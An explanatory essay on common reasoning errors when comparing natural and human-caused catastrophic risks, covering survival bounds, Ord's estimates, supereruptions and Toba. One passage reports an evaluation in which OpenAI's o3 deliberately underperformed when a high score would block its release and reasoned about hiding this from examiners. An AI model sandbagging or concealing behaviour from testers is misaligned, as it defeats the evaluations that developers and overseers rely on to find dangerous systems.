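# Common reasoning errors in comparing human-caused and natural catastrophic risks

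## What is being compared, and in what units

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill a large share of humanity or cripple civilisation across the world. Natural sources of risk include asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions, while human sources include nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and researchers compare these risks to decide which deserve money and attention. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six of them, and RAND, an American research organisation, supplied the analysis in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

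People often claim that AI is more dangerous than asteroids. Willis and colleagues give figures for how often asteroids of different sizes hit the Earth. A rock about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, hits roughly once a century, though most fall on sea or empty land. A 300-metre rock, which could devastate a country, hits about every 100,000 years, and a three-kilometre one, with global effects, about every 10 million. They give no figure for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, which they call "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions.

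The claim is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies the outcome, period, cause and conditions. The risk from asteroids is high if the outcome is a city-sized explosion, and very low if it is human extinction. The period matters because asteroids have ten times as long to arrive in a thousand years as in a century. A plague that someone designed with an AI's help could count as either an AI risk or a pandemic risk, and Willis and colleagues list amplifying nuclear war and pandemics among AI's gravest effects. The risks also depend on conditions such as whether anyone is watching for asteroids or restraining AI developers.

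### Outcomes

Extinction means the end of the human species. Some researchers require the population to reach zero, while in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise in 2022, any fall below 5,000 people counted as extinction.

Global catastrophe is a looser term. The U.S. Code defines it by events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without giving a number. One threshold listed in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another is the death of 10% of the world's population. The main forecasting studies use the death of more than 10% of living people within five years. By January 2022, COVID-19 had killed an estimated 12.7 million people, which is above the 10-million threshold but only about a sixtieth of the 10% threshold.

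Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and on this definition a permanent global tyranny would qualify even if billions of people lived under it. The statute uses "existential risk" only for extinction. The choice of definition affects AI more than asteroids, because permanent human disempowerment is an outcome people fear from AI but not from asteroids. People often blur the difference when they quote estimates. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI over a century is for existential catastrophe, but ÓhÉigeartaigh, who treats the two terms as interchangeable, reports it as a likelihood of extinction.

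Another error is to confuse the frequency of a hazard with the frequency of an outcome. Willis and colleagues estimate that supereruptions, the largest class of volcanic eruption, occur about once every 15,000 years. At that rate, about thirteen have occurred since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and none has wiped out the species. To estimate how often supereruptions would cause human extinction, an analyst has to multiply their frequency by the probability that an eruption of that size kills everyone, which is not in any geological record.

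### Causes

A natural risk is the chance of a catastrophe from a process that would exist without human technology. An anthropogenic, or human-caused, risk comes from human activity. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, makes a similar distinction based on the origin of the hazard, but shows that risks from natural hazards also depend on people. Risk analysts usually break a risk into the hazard, the population exposed to it, and that population's vulnerability. People shape exposure and vulnerability for almost every hazard on Baum's list. The exception is a nearby exploding star, which would be too severe for anything people do now to matter.

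Disease is the most familiar mixed case. A virus that jumps from a wild animal to a hunter is natural in origin. In the Stone Age it might have killed one isolated band and died out with them, but aircraft can now carry it to every continent within days. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore groups natural pandemics with the human-linked threats. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, treat them as a boundary case. A reader who takes the total for natural risks from one source and the total for human-caused risks from the other may count pandemics twice or miss them.

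A natural event could also trigger a human-caused catastrophe. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which a small object from space prompted some kind of military reaction. Commanders could mistake the explosion of such an object for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Solar storms can also be mistaken for hostile acts. In 1967 one interfered with American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected Soviet jamming.

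Baum suggests that dropping the natural/anthropogenic distinction entirely may help. That seems too strong, since the distinction still separates hazards our ancestors faced from hazards they did not, and many arguments depend on that difference. But anyone ranking risks has to treat the mixed cases consistently. An analyst who counts the accidental war as natural when stressing the danger from space, and again under nuclear war, inflates the total.

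### Rates and periods

Sources give risks per year, per century or per millennium, and converting between them is simple. If an event has the same small chance μ every year, the chance of getting through *t* years without it is e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one event in a century is therefore 1 − e^(−100μ).

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this model to set ceilings on natural extinction risk. The higher μ is, the less likely humanity was to survive this long, so they calculate how high μ can be before that survival becomes implausibly unlikely. For the first ceiling below, μ is 1/14,000, or 0.0000714. Multiplying by 100 gives 0.00714, and 1 − e^(−0.00714) is 0.0071, or about 0.7%.

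| Annual ceiling | Survival record | Chance of surviving that long at this rate | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | about 1 in a million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | about 1 in 10 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 870,000 | genus *Homo*, 2 million years | about 1 in 10 | 0.011% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. For numbers this small, multiplying the annual rate by 100 gives nearly the same answer as the formula, but for frequent events it gives too high a probability. If asteroids of a given size strike once a century on average, the chance of a strike in any given century is 63%, not 100%, because some centuries get more than one and others get none.

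Comparing probabilities over different periods can make the larger figure look smaller. For the same 200,000 years, Baum uses a rule of thumb for events that have never happened, which puts the chance per period at 1/(3*n*) after *n* periods without one. The result is about two in a million per year, which Baum also states as 0.2% per millennium. The 0.11% in the table looks smaller only because it covers a century. Over a millennium, the 1-in-87,000 ceiling comes to 1.1%, more than five times Baum's figure.

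The formula assumes a constant rate, which is reasonable for asteroids over human history but doubtful for AI. Spread evenly over a century, a 10% risk is about 1 in 950 each year. But almost all of that risk might fall within two decades, and the annual average would then be too low for those years and too high for the rest. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that their model also works for a changing rate, but it then bounds only the average rate over the whole period.

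The conditions an estimate assumes can matter more than any of this arithmetic. According to one estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, asteroids at least a kilometre across strike the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which is a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. Both figures can be right, because the first is for an average century and the second takes into account what astronomers have found. They have traced the paths of some 95% of asteroids that size and found none on course for the Earth, which leaves roughly a twentieth of the original risk.

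### Evidence and belief

Much of the dispute is about how evidence should change a probability. For example, suppose a shop has 100 light bulbs, 10 of them faulty. A sound bulb has an 80% chance of lasting a year, and a faulty one has a 20% chance. A customer buys a bulb at random, and it still works a year later. How likely is it to be faulty?

The base rate is how often something occurs among a set of cases, here 10 faulty bulbs in 100. The set is called the reference class, and choosing a different one can change the base rate. If one in 50 of all the manufacturer's bulbs is faulty, using its whole output as the reference class gives a base rate of 2%. The customer's prior is the probability they assign to the bulb being faulty before seeing how it performs. With nothing else to go on, the shop's 10% is a sensible prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the evidence would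 be if the hypothesis were true, here 20% for "faulty" and 80% for "sound".

Bayesian updating combines the two. Of the 10 faulty bulbs, 2 should still be working after a year, as should 72 of the 90 sound ones. So the chance that this working bulb is faulty is 2 in 74, or 2.7%, down from 10%. People often confuse this with the 20% chance that a faulty bulb will still be working after a year.

In the survival argument, humanity takes the place of the bulb, and e^(−μt) is the likelihood of an extinction rate μ given that people have lasted *t* years. The one-in-a-million entry in the table is such a likelihood, and the probability that the true rate is that high also depends on a prior. Only a prior that very strongly favored such a rate could make it plausible, but the rates with one-in-ten entries are harder to rule out.

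Humanity also has no single obvious reference class. Other mammals are one possibility, and the published extinction rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list for them range from 0.023 to 1.8 per million species-years, almost an eightyfold spread. Choosing a reference class is harder for AI, because nobody has observed a series of civilisations building it.

A short record is a poor substitute for a base rate. Baum applies a rule of thumb for estimating the probability of events that have not yet happened to nuclear weapons, which had then existed for 77 years, and gets about 0.4% a year, or roughly one in three over a century. This would be implausibly high as a forecast of extinction by nuclear war. The rule gives a high estimate for anything new, dangerous or harmless, because a short record rules out very little.

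Probabilities also differ in the evidence behind them. The interval between impacts is a measured frequency, which researchers estimate from craters and telescope surveys. A degree of belief is a person's confidence in a claim, expressed as a number. President Kennedy's odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, "somewhere between one out of three and even", were a degree of belief, since there was no set of similar crises to count. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take Kennedy's lower figure and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction. That gives a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for the year, more than four times their most conservative upper bound on natural risk. Both inputs are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If only one war in ten thousand would cause extinction, the risk is 1 in 30,000, which is below that bound.

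Estimates of natural risks, like those of technological risks, can be uncertain and depend partly on judgement. The published estimates listed by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for the interval between eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres include 17,000 years and 1.1 million years. Even with a good count of asteroids, the chance that a given impact would kill everyone remains a judgement. Some scholars think that groups of people would survive even an asteroid as large as the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out.

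### What counts as an error

A reasoning error is a step that would mislead whether or not its conclusion is true. Suppose someone compares a 10% chance of AI catastrophe this century with a 1-in-10-million annual chance of a three-kilometre asteroid impact, and concludes that AI is a million times more dangerous. This compares a century's risk with a year's. If both are measured over a century, the ratio drops to ten thousand. AI still ranks higher on those inputs, but the same error could reverse the ranking if the two risks were closer.

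The same standard applies to reassuring arguments. Someone who infers that AI is safe because it has never caused a global catastrophe is relying on too short a record, even if AI is perfectly safe.

A wrong conclusion, however, does not prove that the reasoning was faulty. The customer who concludes that the working bulb is sound has reasoned well but will be wrong about one time in 37. Two people can start from different priors, update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree. Either may have chosen a poor prior, but their disagreement alone does not show that one did.

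People who avoid these errors can still hold any of four positions on the comparison. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold that human-caused extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, because humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risks can be, and there is no similar limit for the new ones. Baum replies that natural risks may be much larger than this suggests, since the hazards our ancestors survived now strike a civilisation that depends on power grids and global supply chains. AI sceptics think the danger from AI in particular is overrated, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that many research leaders consider extinction by AI highly unlikely. Others hold that probability estimates for unprecedented events are too weak to rank the two kinds of risk either way.

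## The case that human-caused risks exceed natural ones

Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars have threatened *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years without wiping it out. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and chatbots like ChatGPT for four. People who think human-caused risks are greater than natural ones usually start from this contrast.

Toby Ord gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020). Like the astronomer Carl Sagan in the 1980s, he thinks that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, and that people now threaten their own future more than nature does.

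Ord relies on humanity's long survival as evidence partly because it covers hazards that nobody has discovered. Astronomers learned of gamma-ray bursts, for example, only because American satellites built to detect nuclear tests kept picking up flashes from other galaxies. Analysts who add up the known hazards can never be sure their list is complete, but humanity has survived the unlisted ones too. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord also says that people have probably become harder to wipe out. They lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, but now they live on many continents and grow many more kinds of crop.

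### Ord's estimates

Ord's book gives his personal estimates of the chance that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

| Cause | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural causes** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
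| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human causes, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human causes | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

Ord leaves naturally arising pandemics out of the natural total because modern travel and farming may have raised that risk. The human-linked rows add up to 19%, or 18% if the risks are independent, and AI accounts for more than half of that. His ranking would hold without AI, because nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together come to 0.3%, 30 times his natural total.

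These estimates are judgements, and Ord derived some of them from cruder ones. For AI, he estimated about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of the future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds this surprisingly precise for such a topic and thinks some of the true risks could be orders of magnitude lower. He also finds it unclear whether the one-in-ten figure for AI covers only systems that seize power for themselves or also systems that obey a tyrant. He was surprised that Ord rated unforeseen human causes about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The "unforeseen" and "other" rows account for more than a quarter of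 the human total, although they have the least evidence.

Moderate errors would not reverse the ranking, however. If every estimate of human-caused risk were ten times too high and the natural total ten times too low, human-caused risk would still be about 17 times greater than natural risk. To reverse the ranking, a critic has to show that the human-caused estimates are too high by a factor of a thousand or more, or that Ord has badly underestimated natural risk.

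In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord declined to give new figures because none had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He counted it as good news that language models had absorbed a great deal about human values. Governments had also begun to take AI risk seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. In the November 2025 interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he considered AI the greatest current risk and the case for worrying about it "certainly less speculative now".

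In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038. His probability that such AI arrives this century should therefore be well above the 50% he used in 2020. If he raised it to 90% and kept his 20% chance that people would lose control, the overall risk would be 18%. It would stay at 10% only if he had also become more confident that people would keep control.

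### The survival bound

The low estimate of natural risk is based on more than Ord's judgement. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derive an upper limit on that risk from how long humanity has survived.

If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μt). In Ord's example, a risk of 1% per century would have given humanity about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. Either people have been extraordinarily lucky or the risk is lower than 1% per century.

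To turn this into a ceiling on the annual rate, one has to choose *L*, the lowest acceptable chance of having survived this long. Setting e^(−μt) equal to *L* and solving for the rate gives μ = −ln(*L*)/*t*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a record of 200,000 years, an *L* of 0.1 gives a ceiling of 2.303/200,000, or 0.0000115 a year, which is about 1 in 87,000. An *L* of one in a million gives 13.816/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

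Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call *L* a relative likelihood because they divide humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years at each extinction rate by its chance at a very low rate of 1 in 100 million a year. The chance at that low rate is 99.8%, so dividing by it makes almost no difference.

The answer depends on when the record starts. Anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. Fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, but their braincases may be more primitive. The record could also start with our split from the Neanderthals or the origin of the genus *Homo*.

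| Length of record | Starting point | Annual ceiling, *L* = 0.1 | Annual ceiling, *L* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | Ethiopian fossils | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | Moroccan fossils | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 588,000 years | Split from Neanderthals | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 2 million years | Origin of *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

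Ord sometimes simplifies the result, saying that 2,000 centuries of survival suggest a natural risk below 1 in 2,000 per century. But at exactly 1 in 2,000, humanity would have had a 37% chance of lasting this long, so its survival is only weak evidence against that rate. The 1 in 10,000 in his table is closer to the two-million-year upper bound of about 1 in 8,700 per century.

That ceiling is also the least reliable. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. The genus's record may therefore understate the extinction risk to a single species.

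Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also test whether the bound is misleading because only survivors can calculate it, and conclude that the effect is probably small. A more basic limit is that the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. If modern conditions have made a natural hazard worse, the old record shows only how much the risk must have grown to reach a given level. For example, for a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern life would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the tightest bound.

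### Other species

If the ceilings are right, similar species should die out at lower rates, and catastrophes big enough to kill everyone should be rarer still. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked both predictions. The highest published extinction rate they give for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The past 541 million years included five major mass extinctions and 13 lesser ones, or about one every 30 million years. By one estimate, supereruptions happen more often than every ceiling in the table except 1 in 14,000 a year, but the smaller ones do not necessarily threaten the whole species.

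These comparisons are useful because the histories of other species had little effect on whether anyone would be around to study them. They support the ceilings from the 200,000-year record, which are well above all the extinction rates for other species. They give less support to the tightest ceiling, 1 in 870,000. The highest mammal rate is above it, and a median hominin lifespan of 620,000 years implies a rate just below it, assuming a constant risk. Some of the other hominins, though, may have died out because of our own ancestors. Humans may also be safer than a typical mammal, since they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything, but that is a separate argument.

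### Why a short record does not show a high risk

The bound on natural risk does not show that technology is dangerous. Ord accepts this, and told Wiblin and colleagues that survival "doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high". He argues that people might start out worried about both asteroids and new weapons, and that 2,000 centuries of survival should reassure them only about asteroids.

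How worried people should remain about the weapons depends on their initial estimate of the risk. Suppose a person considers two possible extinction rates for a hazard, 1 in 1,000 a year and 1 in 10 million a year, and gives each a 50% chance. If the hazard is natural, 200,000 years of survival practically rules out the higher rate. If it is a technology that has existed for 81 years, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving that long even at the higher rate, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 48%. The person would now estimate that the technology is thousands of times more dangerous than the natural hazard, despite starting with the same estimate for both.

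But if the same person had initially given the higher rate only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the two hazards would end up almost equal. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the person's prior.

The problem is clearer when the survival formula is applied to new technologies. For 81 years of nuclear weapons without extinction, the looser test gives a ceiling of 2.303/81, or about 2.8% a year. For four years of chatbots, it gives a ceiling of 0.58 a year, which converts to a 44% chance of extinction in any one year (1 − e^(−0.58)). Someone who skipped the conversion might report 58%.

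Both numbers are ceilings that depend on the length of the track record, and neither estimates the danger. The nuclear ceiling is about 2,500 times the natural one only because 200,000 years is about 2,500 times as long as 81 years. The same calculation would give 2.8% for any harmless product that went on sale in 1945. The ceiling for chatbots will fall to 0.46 in a year even if nothing about chatbots changes.

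A short record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. If chatbots had a 5% chance of causing human extinction each year, humanity would still have an 81% chance of surviving four years. And the systems of 2022 were much weaker than those of 2026, so the early years are weak evidence about the risk in later ones.

Humanity's survival tells us a little about human-caused risks, and Ord thinks how much depends on why people survived. If they survived because large asteroids rarely hit the Earth, their survival has no bearing on nuclear war. If they survived because they could cope with sudden changes in climate, some of that resilience should also help them after a human-caused disaster. That would somewhat lower the estimates of human-caused risk, though Ord does not say by how much.

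### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recognize that their bound covers only natural risks. Their main evidence on human-caused risks is a calculation about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Multiplying Kennedy's one-in-three odds of nuclear war by an assumed 0.1% chance that such a war would cause extinction gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for 1962. That exceeds all their upper bounds on natural extinction risk, the tightest of them by a factor of more than 250.

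Kennedy knew far more about the crisis than most people, but nobody can check whether one in three was too high or too low.

The 0.1% matters more, and the paper does not explain how it was derived. The proposed mechanism is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Ord explained in 2024 that he had not rated nuclear war higher because scientists knew of no way for even an all-out war with current arsenals to cause extinction. That does not make the chance zero. People worried about nuclear weapons for 38 years before anyone worked out that the weapons might cause a nuclear winter, and Ord thinks they were right to worry, but the 0.1% is still a placeholder. With Kennedy's lower odds, the risk in 1962 exceeds the most conservative ceiling only if at least one nuclear war in 4,800 would end in extinction. It exceeds the tightest ceiling if at least one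 in 290,000 would.

The choice of year is a bigger weakness. The natural ceiling applies to an average year, but 1962 was probably the most dangerous year of the nuclear age. If it had been the only dangerous one, averaging the same inputs over 81 years would give a risk of about 1 in 240,000 a year, well below both ceilings from the 200,000-year record. If each of the other years carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, the average would be about 1 in 71,000, slightly above the less conservative ceiling but far below the conservative one, which the example is supposed to exceed.

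Ord's figure for nuclear war has the same problem. One in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which does not exceed either of the ceilings on natural risk based on 200,000 years of human survival. The real natural risk may be far below its ceiling, so nuclear war could still be the greater risk. But to show that it is, Ord needs the two-million-year record or a direct estimate of the natural hazards.

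As its other example, the paper cites a rough suggestion of a 1% chance that human activity will warm the planet by 20°C, which would leave most of it uninhabitable. This example has become less convincing. In his 2024 talk, Ord noted that the world was no longer on the worst emissions path, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now thought it 95% likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause less than 5°C of warming. Even at 5°C per doubling, it would take about four doublings to reach 20°C.

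### Evidence about the technologies themselves

Critics can show that a technology is more dangerous than nature without showing that a catastrophe is very likely, but they need some reason to think one could happen and some idea of how likely it is. The looser ceiling on natural extinction risk, based on 200,000 years of human survival, is about 0.11% per century. If there is a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century, the risk from AI exceeds that ceiling if such a system would cause extinction at least one time in about 430. Ord's 20% is far higher than the ranking requires, although his figure also includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

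Pandemics allow the most direct comparison, because the natural and engineered versions work in similar ways. Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host often hinders that, but someone designing a weapon can aim to make a germ deadly. This is Ord's main reason for putting the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from natural ones at 1 in 10,000.

Laboratory accidents are well documented. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British facility through a badly maintained pipe, and after repairs it leaked again within two weeks. But Ord does not think such accidents account for much of the risk of extinction, since even a strain that researchers had made more dangerous would be unlikely to kill everyone. He worries more about military programmes and about groups that want to kill as many people as possible.

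Few people seem to want to kill millions. Wiblin told Ord that, given how easy it looks to cause harm, he would expect many more disasters on that scale than have happened. Ord agreed that this was some comfort. But if a hundred times as many people gain the ability to make a lethal germ, the past behaviour of the few who had it is a poor guide. That is a good reason to distrust the reassuring record, but it is not enough to support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

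Ord observes that intelligence and the ability to work together give humans control over the future of blackbirds and orangutans. A more capable AI system could gain similar control over the future of humans. This is a way control could pass to machines, but it doesn't establish how likely they would be to use it against people.

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord describes experiments on OpenAI's o3 model by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. When the model read that a high score would stop its release, it sometimes did badly on purpose and wrote in its reasoning that it should hide this from its examiners. Such behaviour makes a loss of control over AI more plausible, since developers rely on tests to find dangerous systems, but a model that does this is still far from one that could kill everyone.

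In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also says that AI research done by AI could add to the danger. Capabilities could improve faster than safety research, and a system with bad goals might pass them on to the systems it builds. Society would have less time to learn from smaller accidents. The leading developer could also pull far ahead of its rivals, which would encourage racing and concentrate power. Ord thinks runaway growth in AI capabilities is unlikely, but likely enough to be one of the biggest issues in the field.

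Turning any of this into a number takes a good deal of judgement, and experts reach very different numbers. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Such a figure should not carry the same weight as a measured frequency. But even if it is much too high, human-caused risk could still exceed natural risk. If Ord's 10% for AI were fifty times too high, the corrected figure of 0.2% would still be twenty times his estimate for all natural causes, so the human-caused risk would still be greater provided that he has not underestimated the natural ones.

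## The case that natural risks are being underrated

Low estimates of natural risk assume that the danger has not grown. Baum accepts that asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are probably about as frequent now as they were in the Stone Age, since it would be an odd coincidence if they had become more frequent just as civilisation emerged. But people now live very differently. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and global civilisation is far younger, so the fact that foragers survived for 200,000 years is weak evidence about how global civilisation would cope with such events.

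Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. In 1859 the Carrington event disrupted telegraph systems, and a storm of similar strength followed in 1921. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. At those rates, between 400 and 2,000 have hit the Earth since *Homo sapiens* appeared. Almost all did no harm because people had no electrical equipment to damage, so this record doesn't show that a storm today would be harmless. A repeat could disable power networks, pipelines and satellites, and some studies put the damage at trillions of dollars. Baum acknowledges that these studies do not suggest civilisation would collapse, although nobody has examined that possibility directly or studied larger storms, like those of 775 and 994, as closely.

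Volcanic eruptions can also do damage out of proportion to their size. In 2010 an eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, about 2,000 times smaller than a supereruption, shut down air travel across northern Europe. Baum cites a study of seven places where a moderate eruption could disrupt the world economy, including Taiwan, which makes much of the world's computer chips, and the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route.

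Modern life also protects people through medicine, larger populations and wider geographic spread. Baum acknowledges this, and agrees that because humanity has survived so long, natural hazards that would kill everyone are unlikely to be common. He does not calculate the total natural risk and calls his conclusions tentative. His argument is a good reason to distrust low estimates of the risk of collapse, but it does not show that the risk is high.

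### Diseases that left no trace

The case is stronger for disease. In 2018 David Manheim argued that natural pandemic risk is much more uncertain than the historical record suggests. As Baum explains, a disease that wiped out an isolated group in prehistory might have left nothing for archaeologists to find, so the lack of known cases does not show that such diseases were rare. New diseases also have more chances to start now, because a larger population has more contact with the wild animals that carry them and factory farms give germs another route into humans.

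Manheim's point makes a high risk of extinction compatible with the record, but does not make it likely. To cause extinction, a germ would have to reach the most isolated people and keep spreading as its victims ran out. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt points out in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that this is why new diseases do not usually wipe out their hosts. The exceptions tend to be germs that stay infectious for a long time or also live in another species without killing it.

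Smaller pandemics are common enough to count, but researchers disagree even about how likely those are. *Estimated future mortality from pathogens of epidemic and pandemic potential* (2023) puts the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) criticises this kind of modelling for giving very deadly outbreaks "historically unrealistic probabilities".

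### How often supereruptions happen

Estimates for volcanoes have changed even more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two estimates of the interval between eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres, 1.1 million years from 2004 and 17,000 years from 2018. The later figure raises the estimated chance of such an eruption in a given century from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 170.

The newer estimate fits the recent past much better. Baum lists four eruptions of roughly this size or larger in the last 100,000 years, in Indonesia, New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala. An interval of 17,000 years implies about six in that time, compared with 0.09 for an interval of 1.1 million years.

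A 65-fold increase in the estimated frequency of supereruptions does not greatly increase the risk of extinction, because it means humanity has also survived more of them. If one occurs every 17,000 years, the ceiling on natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year implies that at most a fifth of supereruptions could kill everyone. Humanity's survival places no such limit on how many could cause a worldwide famine, so the risk of that outcome is 65 times higher than the old estimate implied.

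### Did Toba nearly end humanity?

The largest eruption in human history was at Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. EarthSky, a science news site, describes the hypothesis that sulphur from the eruption blocked sunlight and caused a "volcanic winter" that reduced humanity to fewer than 10,000 people. Steinhardt repeats a claim that the population fell by 97%. If that were true, a slightly worse eruption might have ended the species, and our survival would owe a lot to luck.

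Most of the recent evidence is against it. One 2009 climate model predicted global cooling of 8 to 17°C, but a 2021 model predicted less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where people lived. The results depend heavily on how much sulphur reached the upper atmosphere, and estimates of that range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes.

In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects directly in mud from Lake Chala in eastern Africa. Each year the lake forms a dark layer in the wetter months and a pale layer in the dry season, when algae called diatoms bloom. Just above a thin band of Toba's ash, the team found a thick pale layer, indicating a cool and unusually long dry season, then a faint dark one, indicating poor rains. The cooling was modest and the drought lasted less than two years.

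Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had warned that earlier African climate records could have missed a short, severe disaster because they averaged conditions over decades. The lake record fills that gap. It covers only one site, but that site is in the region where the hypothesis places the near-extinction.

Archaeologists have also found evidence that people lived through the eruption. In the University of Queensland's *Stone tools reveal humans survived volcanic super eruption* (2020), the archaeologist Chris Clarkson says that populations in southern Africa thrived afterwards. On Sumatra itself, researchers found human teeth between 63,000 and 73,000 years old.

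Arabia may have fared worse. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (Bretzke, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of people at the site about 125,000 and 59,000 years ago, but none in between. Toba could have contributed to that gap, but a cave record suggests that the region began drying out about 4,000 years before the eruption.

The genetic evidence is harder to interpret. EarthSky reports that human DNA shows a bottleneck, a sharp fall in population that reduces genetic diversity, some time after 100,000 years ago. Clarkson says that genetic studies have found no clear bottleneck at the time of Toba. A bottleneck is not necessarily the result of a disaster, because a population founded by a few migrants would also have reduced diversity.

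Estimates of past population size also depend on how geneticists model ancestry. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* compares two models using genomes from 26 present-day populations. A model in which two ancestral groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 290,000 years ago fits the data much better than one with a single, freely mixing population. Geneticists who assume a single population can mistake the effects of such a split for a change in population size. This does not rule out a bottleneck at the time of the Toba eruption, but it is a reason not to infer one from DNA alone.

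*Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* finds that after an eruption 7,300 years ago, populations right next to the volcano collapsed while some others nearby grew. If the Toba eruption followed the same pattern, it could have wiped out some groups without threatening the species.

The new evidence makes natural extinction look less likely, which supports Ord's side of the argument. It is much less reassuring about famine, because foragers could move or change their diet during two bad years, whereas most people today depend on farms and trade.

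### Why survival does not rule out catastrophe

Suppose a natural disaster killed half of humanity every thousand years, and the population grew by 0.1% a year in between. At that rate it would double in about 700 years, so humanity would recover each time. After 200,000 years humanity would have survived 200 such disasters, but the formula for the survival bound would give the same ceiling on extinction risk as if none had happened. It is therefore a mistake to use the formula to argue that natural disasters are unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity, even if such disasters are rare.

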